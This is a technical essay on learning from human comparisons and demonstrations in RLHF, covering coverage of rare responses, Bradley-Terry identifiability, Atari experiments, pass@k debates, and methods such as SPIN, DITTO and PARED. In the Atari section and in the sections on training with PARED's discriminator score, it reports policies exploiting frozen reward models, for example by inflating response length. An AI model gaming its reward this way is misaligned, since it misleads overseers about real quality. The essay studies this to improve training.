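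But both numbers are multiplied by a coverage term, and each batch has to be larger than a threshold set by coverage. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner that starts from the initial policy, online or not, needs about as many samples as the target's coverage coefficient, because with fewer it may never sample the best response. Sampling in rounds makes learning much faster once useful responses have appeared, but it does little to make the first C appear sooner.

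The remaining option is to explore deliberately. Xiong and colleagues pair a main policy, which follows the current best estimate of the reward, with a second policy called the enhancer. The enhancer is chosen to produce responses whose features differ from the main policy's in directions where past comparisons leave the reward uncertain, while staying fairly close to the main policy in KL divergence. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises earlier exploration bonuses because they depend on what the current policy is expected to write, although the learner mostly relies on past comparisons. It computes the bonus from those comparisons instead, and reports better results than strong online baselines.

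Researchers disagree about whether such bonuses are necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that a learner can sample from its current best policy without them. The KL penalty makes this plausible. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy's probability for any response is within a factor of e^(R/β) of the reference policy's, which is about 20 in the example with β = 1. D's probability can therefore never fall below 0.1%, so annotators will continue to see it. The same limit prevents C's probability from rising above 20 in a million. The paper's experiments use six possible actions, so they don't test what happens when the learner would almost never try the best response.

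Exploration bonuses have a similar limit. To make C as likely as a common response, a bonus would have to be about 14β, and the algorithm would have to apply it to the right kind of text before anyone had seen an example. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in theory with a sampler that chooses responses to span the space of features, which removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. It works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the developer can produce responses with whatever features the design requires. For a response like C, the most direct way to do this is to ask a person to write one.

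### Comparisons as a graph

Coverage describes how often responses appear, but whether the comparisons can put them on one scale also depends on which responses are compared with each other. Statisticians worked this out for sports leagues and taste tests long before language models existed.

Draw a point for each response and an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show that the arrows determine what the model can estimate about any two responses:

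- If there are paths of arrows in both directions between them, the fitted probability that one beats the other is strictly between 0 and 1.
- If there is a path in one direction only, the fitted probability is exactly 1.
- If there is no path in either direction, the fitted probability is arbitrary, and every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, make the same point about groups. If the responses fall into two groups and nobody has compared a member of one with a member of the other, no amount of data from within the groups will rank responses across them. The rewards all have finite estimates, unique up to an added constant, only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) attributes this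 theorem to Ford, who proved it in 1957.

Upsets create the paths in both directions. D beats A 95% of the time, so after a few dozen comparisons A will probably have won at least once, which makes the estimated gap finite. With a gap of 7, an upset happens about once in 1,100 comparisons, so a developer with 100 comparisons would probably see none and could conclude only that the gap is large.

This causes trouble for methods that count each demonstration as better than any sample from the policy. In the example, arrows run from C to A, B and D, and none run back. Raising C's reward always makes these data slightly more probable, so the best fit puts C's reward infinitely far above the others. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the same problem for ordinary comparisons when the loss treats every label as certain, since a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite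 gap in reward. People who repeatedly judged a close pair would sometimes prefer the output with the lower reward, but this never happens when the developer simply assumes that the demonstration is better, however many demonstrations there are.

In practice, developers stop training early, bound the scores or penalize large ones. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, subtracts half the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. This penalty keeps the fitted gap between two scores finite, but the gap doesn't measure quality because it depends on how many demonstrations the developer collected and how strong the penalty is. Suppose the true gap between C and B is 1, the developer assumes that C beats B every time, and there are no other data. With this penalty, the fitted gap is 0.7 after one such pair, 3.9 after 100 and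 7.8 after 10,000.

### How far a reward model can generalise

The graph argument treats responses as separate items, but a reward model uses one network to score every prompt and response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the classical theory does not directly apply to such a model. Training on a comparison between responses A and B also changes the score of response C if the network represents C similarly.

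In the smallest example from Song and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of two features, and three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Comparisons between the first two responses determine how much the reward changes from the first to the second. It must change by the same amount from the second to the third, although nobody has compared the third with anything.

Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each, and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and reinforcement learning raised its probability and lowered that of responses that had won comparisons. The researchers then removed the shared features, so that comparing two responses gave no information about the others. In that version, with 500 responses, DPO raised the average probability of the responses that were never compared,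 even though their rewards could be arbitrarily bad.

The reward model can generalise to C if whatever makes C good also varies among the samples. If C is better because it is clearer, for example, and A, B and D differ in clarity, the model may well score C correctly. If C depends on an idea that appears in none of the samples, no comparison provides evidence of that idea's value. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a version of this problem on a larger scale. When annotators compare code only with other code, the data give no basis for comparing scores across domains.

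*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) looked for the effect in real data by measuring how well the comparisons in several public datasets connect to the responses in one test set, UltraFeedback. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF separated responses by fairly large margins, but these datasets had low connectivity to the test set, and the models did worse than one trained on SHP. SHP had the highest connectivity, but training on UltraFeedback's own comparisons gave the best accuracy because the margins were larger. The datasets also differ in their topics and annotators, so this is modest evidence for the theory.

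Even perfect generalisation would solve only part of the problem, because a correct score for C is useful only if something else enables the policy to produce C.

### Ordering C against D

On the example prompt, a developer who has both sources still lacks direct evidence about whether C or D is better.

| Pair | Share of sampled pairs that contain both | What people write |
|---|---|---|
| B and D | 1.5% | B, never D |
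| B and C | less than one in a million | C three times as often as B |
| C and D | one in 25 million | C, never D |

The developer can compare C and D through B, which appears in both sources. D's reward is 2 above B's and C's is 1.1/λ above it, so D is better if the writer's rationality parameter λ is above 0.55, and C is better if it is below. Sampling error is a minor concern. With 1,000 comparisons of B and D, 1,000 demonstrations and a known λ of 1.1, the difference between the rewards of C and D is 1, with a standard error of about 0.12. The larger problem is that the developer can't determine λ when the sources have only one response in common. A second shared response would be enough. If people also sometimes wrote A, the developer could find λ by dividing the log-odds of writing B over A by the reward gap between them, which the comparisons had already established (again assuming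 that the writer has no habits unrelated to quality).

Chaining also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if people's preferences do not fit the model exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developer sampled. People might prefer D to B because D is more thorough, and C to B because C is shorter, then choose between C and D in a way that neither comparison predicts. Chaining would still produce a prediction for that choice, with no sign that it was wrong.

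It is more reliable to enter the demonstration as a candidate in the comparisons. The developer shows annotators C next to D and asks which is better, without assuming that the demonstration wins. Annotators in the example would choose D 73% of the time, so the majority of 11 independent judgements would be right about 95% of the time. If the developer sampled pairs from the policy instead, it would take about 275 million to get 11 that compare C with D. Because C sometimes wins and sometimes loses, its reward has a finite estimate. The developer doesn't need a value for λ or a model of how people write.

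The developer could also get C into the comparisons by fine-tuning the policy on the demonstrations before sampling. If SFT raised C's probability to 1% and left D's at 2%, one sampled pair in 2,500 would contain both. But SFT may also lower D's probability, in which case the developer would gain C but lose D.

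## Experiments where demonstrations supply what sampling misses

The idea of imitating demonstrations and then collecting comparisons predates its use in chatbots. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used both to train agents on nine video games without showing them the score. They expected comparisons alone to have two weaknesses. An agent that explores at random keeps ending up in similar, unproductive situations, which leaves annotators little to compare. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits per hour of human work.

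### Nine Atari games

An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, and shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. In most runs the annotator was a program with access to the true score, so human error had little effect on the results.

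| Game | Demonstrated episodes | Expert's average score | Comparisons only | Both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 5 | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 5 | 71,023 | no gain from extra comparisons | 35,000 |
| Q\*bert | 5 | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 4 | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 7 | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
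| Breakout | 9 | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 5 | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | 3 | −8 | 19 | 19 |

The scores are for 6,800 comparisons, and the agents in the last column also had some labels that the researchers generated automatically from the demonstrations.

Demonstrations made a large difference in the first four games. Ibarz and colleagues chose Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero because an agent rarely stumbles on a reward in them. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a high proportion of the clip pairs contained no reward in either clip, so the annotator had no reason to prefer one. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them.

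Demonstrations alone were not enough either. Adding comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and in six games it did so even with the shortest schedule. In Enduro, where the expert played badly, demonstrations hurt the agent's performance.

### Help for the policy and help for the reward model

The policy imitated the demonstrations before anyone compared its behaviour, and for the rest of training an extra loss term pushed it to assign higher values to the expert's actions than to the alternatives. In some runs, the researchers also paired clips from the early policy with clips from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration clips as better. This added as many as 1,000 pairs to the reward model's data without any work for the annotator.

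Runs without these automatic labels show how much the policy itself gained from demonstrations. The reward model in those runs never saw a demonstration, although it did learn from clips of a policy that had imitated some. The runs still scored much higher than comparisons alone in all four demonstration-dependent games. Two variations that the researchers counted as failures also suggest that the policy got most of the benefit. When they gradually removed the extra loss term, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent needed the demonstrations throughout training. When they asked for comparisons between pairs of demonstration clips, so that the reward model would cover more situations, performance did not change.

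Automatic labels raised scores further in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye they were essential, because without them the comparisons made the agent much worse than pure imitation. They hurt performance in Breakout, where the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it. The expert never did this. Like response D in the four-response example, tunnelling was better than anything in the demonstrations, so the labels taught the reward model to prefer the expert's weaker play.

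Human annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this did not make up for missing demonstrations, because the resulting reward led the agent to repeat the same behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

Even with demonstrations, training still needed fresh comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found behaviour that the model scored too highly, and its true score collapsed. When comparisons arrived during training, annotators could mark such behaviour down as soon as it appeared.

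### Problems on which every attempt fails

The same difficulty is more severe in recent work on language models. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. Training raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. If every attempt is wrong, every score equals the average and the update is zero.

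Sampling often fails to produce any correct solution. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a standard mathematics training set. They collected 256 problems that it had failed 128 times in a row and tried several ways to make it explore more, including a bonus for less predictable text, larger updates for rare successes, and a reward for the best of several attempts. None noticeably increased the number of problems it could solve.

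Their own method shows the model the opening of a human solution and tells it to continue. They use the shortest opening that lets the model succeed at least once. If none does, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts include an opening. The model trains only on its own continuations, not on the human text, and the program checks those continuations as usual.

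The table gives the share of the hard problems that the trained model solved without help, in one attempt and within 16 attempts. Before training, the model solved 0.6% in one attempt and 7.4% within 16.

| Training problems | No human openings | With human openings |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6%, 32.9% | 15.5%, 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2%, 23.8% | 14.3%, 38.9% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2%, 25.1% | 14.0%, 36.4% |

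On the hard problems alone, ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for most of the improvement. It can work because a model may fail a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, it has about a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row. The human openings mattered more when the training set also contained easy problems, since without them the model improved mainly on the easy ones. The openings also helped on problems outside the training set. With 1,000 easy problems included in training, they raised the 16-attempt success rate on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, from 60.1% to 70.4%.

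Practice with a human opening also helps the model when the opening is removed. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because models with long chains of reasoning go back over earlier steps as they continue, restating the human's ideas in their own words, and so learn to reach those steps unaided. To test this, the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. Under this instruction, it solved more problems when given the opening but fewer without it, as their explanation predicts.

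Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, train on very few demonstrations. In each of three rounds, they give the model 256 attempts at every training problem, then select 10 problems it rarely solves and 10 it never solves. The model trains briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The original models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases. Their method made 226 of these solvable, but 38 cases that the original models had solved were no longer solved.

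However, some of the original models' scores look too low. Qwen3-8B solved no problems on its first attempt at AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, although Qu and colleagues measured 48% for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Plain reinforcement learning also tripled Qwen3-8B's success rate within 256 attempts on that test, from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method achieved. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to present an answer properly. The comparison also changes both the choice of training problems and the demonstrations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the 20 solutions.

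### From answer checkers to reward models

These experiments rely on automatic answer checks, not on people's comparisons. Training with a reward model learned from comparisons has the same coverage problem, but the developer may not notice it. Such a model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so when every attempt is poor, the update still favours the least bad one instead of vanishing.

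A checker also scores a good solution correctly the first time one appears. A reward model that has learned only from the policy's own samples may score that solution badly, and training would then push the policy away from it again. Demonstrations in preference training therefore have to be used to train the reward model as well as the policy, as they were in Private Eye. The developer could also ask annotators to compare several continuations of a human-written opening, which would bring responses like C into the comparisons.

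### Whether reinforcement learning can find such solutions alone

Demonstrations would matter less if reinforcement learning regularly discovered solutions that the original model could not produce. Researchers test whether it does with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens to hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%,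 while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A model can sometimes guess the right answer if it has enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On two competition problems, the original model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones. This suggests that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

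Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations of reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k stayed well above the original model's at every k they plotted.

Later work disputes the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training another 7-billion-parameter model. The model became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total it could solve fell. They blame the losses on continued training on problems the model can already solve. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

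When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Unlike GRPO, their version of the algorithm gives each failure a score of −1 and lowers its probability even when no attempt succeeds. That probability shifts to other responses, which are sometimes correct. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems. On three larger tests, the improvement was between zero and 0.4 points.

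*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar account of the losses. It finds them among problems that the original model solves only occasionally, where the model can settle into a wrong approach during training before it produces a correct attempt.

Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the model has a fixed set of strategies, each of which is the only way to solve some problems, and that training changes only how often the model uses each one. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems, another solves the other 20%, and the model starts by using them equally often. Moving to a 90–10 split raises pass@1 from 50% to 74%, but the original model has the higher pass@3, at 87.5% against 85.3%. The theorem explains why the curves cross, but it can't settle whether training ever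 produces a new strategy, because it assumes that the set is fixed.

Other results from 2026 are mixed:

- *Ring-Zero* (2026) followed a model with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. These are fairly easy problems, so the result says little about hard ones.
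- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained one 19. The ten that the original could not solve stayed unsolved, and the team cancelled a longer run. It did not test ProRL, a recipe for much longer training on more varied tasks, whose developers report that it does extend what a model can solve.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "unsolved in 256 attempts" as if it meant impossible. A model that finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256. In Chen and colleagues' full runs, the model attempted each problem 160 times, eight in each of 20 passes. Even if its probability never changes, a one-in-1,000 solution has about a 15% chance of appearing in 160 attempts, and training can reinforce it once it appears. For a one-in-a-million response like C, the chance is about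 one in 6,000. Reinforcement learning can therefore solve some problems just beyond the limit of the test and still almost never reach responses like C. Most of these experiments also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a solution that is rare for them may be common for a larger model.

### What imitation can damage

Training directly on demonstrations is the simplest way to make a rare response more likely, but it changes much else about the model. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on complete human solutions to their hard problems. Its first-attempt success rate fell from 48.1% to 33.9% on AIME 2025 and from 29.1% to 24.5% on HMMT 2025. Even on the hard problems, it reached only 2.0%, compared with 13.6% for plain reinforcement learning.

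They also tried a milder version, training the model on the human opening followed by a correct continuation it had written itself. This lowered performance less, with the AIME score falling to 38.1% and the HMMT score slightly above its original level at 30.1%. Reinforcement learning after either kind of fine-tuning made no more of the hard problems solvable than reinforcement learning without fine-tuning.

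Qu and colleagues think the trouble is that human solutions follow a different style of reasoning from the model's. When they fine-tuned the model long enough to fit the solutions closely, it memorised them and its later attempts varied too little. When they stopped earlier, it wrote reliably in neither style. Style may also explain why the demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 worked so well for Yue and colleagues, since DeepSeek-R1 is also a language model and wrote them as long chains of reasoning. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the models and the amount of data, so this is only a plausible explanation.

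Mixing expert text into reinforcement learning can make training unstable. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) adds complete expert solutions to the model's own attempts and gives extra weight to important steps to which the model assigns low probability. Qu and colleagues could not get this method to train stably when they used human solutions to their hard problems. *MOER* (2026) uses expert openings that fade out during training, and warns that wrong continuations of a correct opening can make training collapse, with responses growing longer and longer.

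Ibarz and colleagues accidentally found an extreme case of such a mismatch. They had blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own games, which reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

Human openings avoid most of this damage because the model trains only on text it has written, but they help only if the model can use them. If a solution depends on knowledge the model lacks, Qu and colleagues expect that an opening may not be enough and that developers may have to train on the demonstration itself.

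## Why a reward learned from demonstrations tends to stop at the demonstrator

Demonstrations can bring a policy to responses like C, which it would almost never have sampled, but they are less useful for going beyond what the demonstrator wrote. SFT has this limit because it trains the policy to copy the demonstrations. The usual ways of fitting a reward to demonstrations also stop giving the policy any direction once it writes like the demonstrator, even though a learned reward can score any text, including text better than every demonstration, which reinforcement learning might then find.

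### The gradient and where it vanishes

Li and colleagues learn a reward by alternating between two steps. In the first, reinforcement learning trains the policy on the current reward, with the usual KL penalty. In the second, the developer takes a demonstration and a fresh sample from the policy, then adjusts the reward model to raise the demonstration's score and lower the sample's. The steps repeat until neither the policy nor the reward model changes much. Their full method also uses comparisons in the second step, but the procedure works without them.

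The second step follows from maximum likelihood. As before, the best KL-penalised policy for a reward r is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β). If Z(x) is the sum of that expression over all responses, the log-probability of a demonstration y is

log π₀(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Changing the reward model's parameters changes the last two terms. The gradient of log Z(x) is 1/β times the average gradient of r over the responses that the policy writes. Averaging over the demonstrations gives

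(1/β) × [average gradient of r over demonstrations − average gradient of r over policy samples]

Lemma 4.1 in Li and colleagues' paper is the same expression without the factor 1/β, which affects only the size of each step. If every response has its own separate score, the gradient for the score of y becomes

(1/β) × [share of demonstrations that are y − probability that the policy writes y]

This expression is zero for every response once the policy produces each one as often as the demonstrator does. It depends on a response's quality only through how often the demonstrator writes that response.

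In the four-response example, people write B 25% of the time and C 75%, while the policy starts at 60% A, 38% B and 2% D. With β = 1, the first gradient is −0.60 for A, −0.13 for B, +0.75 for C and −0.02 for D, so the score of D, the best response, falls. Training ends when the policy matches the writers, with the same average true reward as theirs, 1.75.

The learned scores are also far from the true rewards. C's score must be 13.9 above B's, although the true gap is 1. Of that 13.9, 12.8 only offsets C's rarity under the starting policy. The likelihood uses the starting policy as the writers' prior, so every difference between their demonstrations and that policy is counted as reward.

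A developer could try to improve the policy further by freezing this reward and halving the KL penalty. The policy would then write C almost every time, and its average true reward would rise from 1.75 to 2, which is better than the writers' average but no better than their best response. This improvement is partly luck. If the starting policy had written B one time in a million and C 38% of the time, the same procedure would have made the policy write B almost every time, and its average true reward would have fallen to 1. With a weaker KL penalty, a frozen reward moves the policy past the demonstrator towards whatever the demonstrator wrote unusually often compared with the starting policy, which need not be better.

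### Ranking demonstrations above samples

Some methods apply a DPO-style loss to pairs of a demonstration and a model sample, without a separate reward model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, SPIN. In each round, the current model answers the prompts in a demonstration dataset, and training raises the probability of each demonstration relative to the model's answer. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round.

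With the logistic loss and perfect optimisation, the policy after round t + 1 satisfies

π_(t+1)(y|x) is proportional to π_t(y|x) × [demonstrator's probability of y / π_t(y|x)]^(1/λ)

where λ is the strength of a penalty for leaving the previous round's model. At λ = 1, a single round reproduces the demonstrator's distribution. At λ = 2, each round halves the remaining error in the log-odds between any two responses that people write. In the example, C would be about 1.25 times as common as B after four rounds and would approach three times as common. A and D would disappear in the first round, because people write neither.

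Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN converges only when the model matches the demonstrations, and they acknowledge that a fixed set of human data therefore limits performance. That limit can still be well above the model's starting point. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on a large set of dialogues generated by an OpenAI model, and ran SPIN on 50,000 prompts from the same set. Its average on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second added 1.3, and later rounds added less and less. Further SFT on the same data added less than one point. SPIN's larger gain shows that the initial SFT had left much of the demonstrations' value unused.

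*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. Its method, DITTO, starts with a short round of SFT, then repeatedly samples from the model and runs DPO. In each batch, 70% of the pairs rank a demonstration above a sample from the current model, 20% rank a demonstration above a sample from an earlier version, and 10% rank a later version's sample above an earlier one's.

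DITTO was tested on 20 authors, with seven training texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the real author, and DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, against 65% for SFT. In a study where 16 people wrote example emails and then judged the models' emails, DITTO won 69% of its comparisons and SFT won 56%. Neither test could show a model surpassing its demonstrator, because the first measured similarity to the author and the second had participants compare the models' emails with each other, not with their own.

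Shaikh and colleagues do offer a theoretical argument that DITTO can outperform the demonstrator, based on earlier work in robotics. It guarantees an improvement when

J* − R_demo > α × KL(π̂ ‖ π*) − α × KL(π̂ ‖ π₀)

Here π̂ is the trained policy, π* is the best KL-penalised policy under the true reward, J* is the value of the penalised objective for π*, R_demo is the demonstrations' average reward and α is the strength of the penalty. For any policy π̂, J* minus the right-hand side equals the average true reward of π̂, so the inequality only restates that π̂ has a higher average true reward than the demonstrations. It does not show when this happens. Elsewhere in the derivation, Shaikh and colleagues assume that the demonstrator already maximises the average reward, in which case no policy could do better.

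The pairs that rank later models above earlier ones are the only part of DITTO that could lead past the demonstrator, because they favour continuing in the direction of training. T-REX and D-REX, two methods from robotics and games, depend on rankings of this kind. Removing these pairs from DITTO lowered the win rate only from 70.1% to 68.1%. Drawing all the model's samples at the start of training, instead of drawing fresh ones as it progressed, lowered the win rate much more, to 57.3%.

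For a single person's style, the ceiling may matter little. One author in the study supplied four demonstrations and also labelled 500 comparisons. When the compared outputs came from the original model, training on all 500 did not reach the author's demonstrated style, presumably because none of the outputs sounded like the author. Even when the outputs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, matching DITTO would have taken more than 500 comparisons. This result covers only one author and one model, but it is what we would expect from the coverage argument.

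### Telling the expert from the model

Another way to learn from demonstrations is to train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a response came from the demonstrator rather than the policy, and to use that estimate as the reward. As the policy improves, the developer refits the discriminator to new samples. If the policy's distribution of responses comes to match the demonstrator's, the best possible discriminator assigns every response a probability of 50%, so all responses receive the same reward.

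*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of this approach on language models. Its method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers: its length, five measures of topic, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their products. Although the title refers to humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations by answering conversational prompts under separate instructions for adult and child users.

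The first experiment used samples from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. The discriminator distinguished these samples from the demonstrations fairly well, with an AUC of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. AUC is the chance that a random demonstration scores higher than a random sample, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 responses to each new prompt and used the discriminator to select one. A language model judge preferred the selected response to a random one of the other 15 only 58.2% of the time, excluding ties. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which is within the margin of error of 50%, the rate expected if selection had no benefit.

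The two results are compatible because recognising an expert's text is a different task from ranking two texts written by the same model. With unlimited data and no restriction on features, a discriminator scores a response by how much more often the expert writes it than the model does. In the four-response example, it gives A and D the same lowest score, because people write neither, and places B above both. If the model wrote 16 responses, the discriminator would almost always select B, which would raise the average true reward from 0.44, for a random response, to 1. Selecting by the true reward instead would pick D whenever it appeared, for an average of 1.55.

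A feature can also separate the two models without varying much among one model's responses. If GPT-5.1's answers were all longer than GPT-OSS-20B's, length alone would give an AUC of 1, but it might not help to choose among 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. Wiliński and colleagues found that the 16 candidates were rather alike, and suggest this as a reason for the small gain. They also trained a discriminator on two sets of responses by GPT-5.1, one written under the instructions for demonstrations and the other under neutral instructions. Its AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 when GPT-OSS-20B wrote the second set. About half of the original discriminator's advantage over guessing therefore seems to depend on which model wrote the text. Part of that half may still reflect quality, since GPT-5.1 probably writes better answers even under neutral instructions.

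### Training on the discriminator's score

Selection is limited to responses the model has already written, so the researchers also used the score as a reward for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, refitting the discriminator throughout. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model to the original, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
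|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| DPO | 46.9% | not tested |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | not tested |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

DPO here ranked each demonstration above a saved sample from the model, without drawing new samples during training. It brought no improvement when training started from the original model, but after SFT it did nearly as well as PARED, with overlapping margins of error. PARED without SFT did better than SFT when there were 500 demonstrations and worse when there were 4,000. This makes sense if a reward built on eight features needs few examples but can capture only a small part of what the demonstrations contain.

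All these figures are win rates against the original Qwen model. They are good evidence that PARED learns something from the demonstrations that SFT misses, but they don't measure how close the trained model came to its demonstrator, GPT-5.1. A trained 3-billion-parameter model could beat the original 86% of the time and still lose nearly every comparison with GPT-5.1.

Not all the information came from demonstrations, because two of the eight features are another model's scores for the response's helpfulness and harmlessness. Wiliński and colleagues tested these scores alone by training on their average, with no discriminator. After SFT, the Qwen model trained this way had a win rate of 73.8%, lower than with SFT alone, so the demonstrations were useful for deciding how to weigh the scores. With Gemma 3 4B, however, the two scores alone gave 75.9% after SFT, more than the 61.8% from PARED.

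PARED's results seem to contradict the claim that the signal runs out. After SFT on 4,000 demonstrations, the discriminator could hardly distinguish the Qwen model's responses from GPT-5.1's (AUC 0.52), yet PARED still raised the win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%. Closer imitation can't explain the gain, because the model's responses moved further from the demonstrations, and a measure of the distance between their features rose from 0.008 to 0.024. Each refit gave half its weight to the original samples, which may have helped by preserving some of the initial reward after the policy changed. The judge may also have favored longer answers. The model's average response grew from 553 to 648 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Wiliński and colleagues accept that the judge's preferences for style or length may account for part of the improvement.

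### Features that mark text as expert-written

Length caused much more trouble when the researchers fitted the discriminator once and did not update it. The discriminator had learned to associate length with the expert, and the policy exploited this by writing longer responses. In the run that started from the SFT model, average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, nearly three times that of the demonstrations. By the end, the discriminator's AUC was 0.076, meaning it almost always scored a response from the policy as more expert than a real demonstration. But the policy's win rate against the original model, as scored by the judge, was only 58.1%, well below that of the SFT model it started from.

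With the reward frozen, the score kept rising after the policy had passed the demonstrator, but only because the policy was exaggerating a feature that had once helped to tell the policy's text from the demonstrator's. Any feature that marks text as the expert's can become such a shortcut, whether or not it is related to quality. When length was removed from the features, freezing the discriminator did almost no harm. The win rate was 83.7% with the discriminator frozen and 84.6% with it refitted.

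Refitting the discriminator suppressed the length shortcut even with length included. Once the policy's answers are as long as the demonstrations, length no longer identifies the expert, and if the answers grow longer still, the refitted reward penalizes the extra length. Refitting would also penalize real improvements. If the policy became more helpful than GPT-5.1, the refitted discriminator would associate the extra helpfulness with the policy, and the reward would push helpfulness back down.

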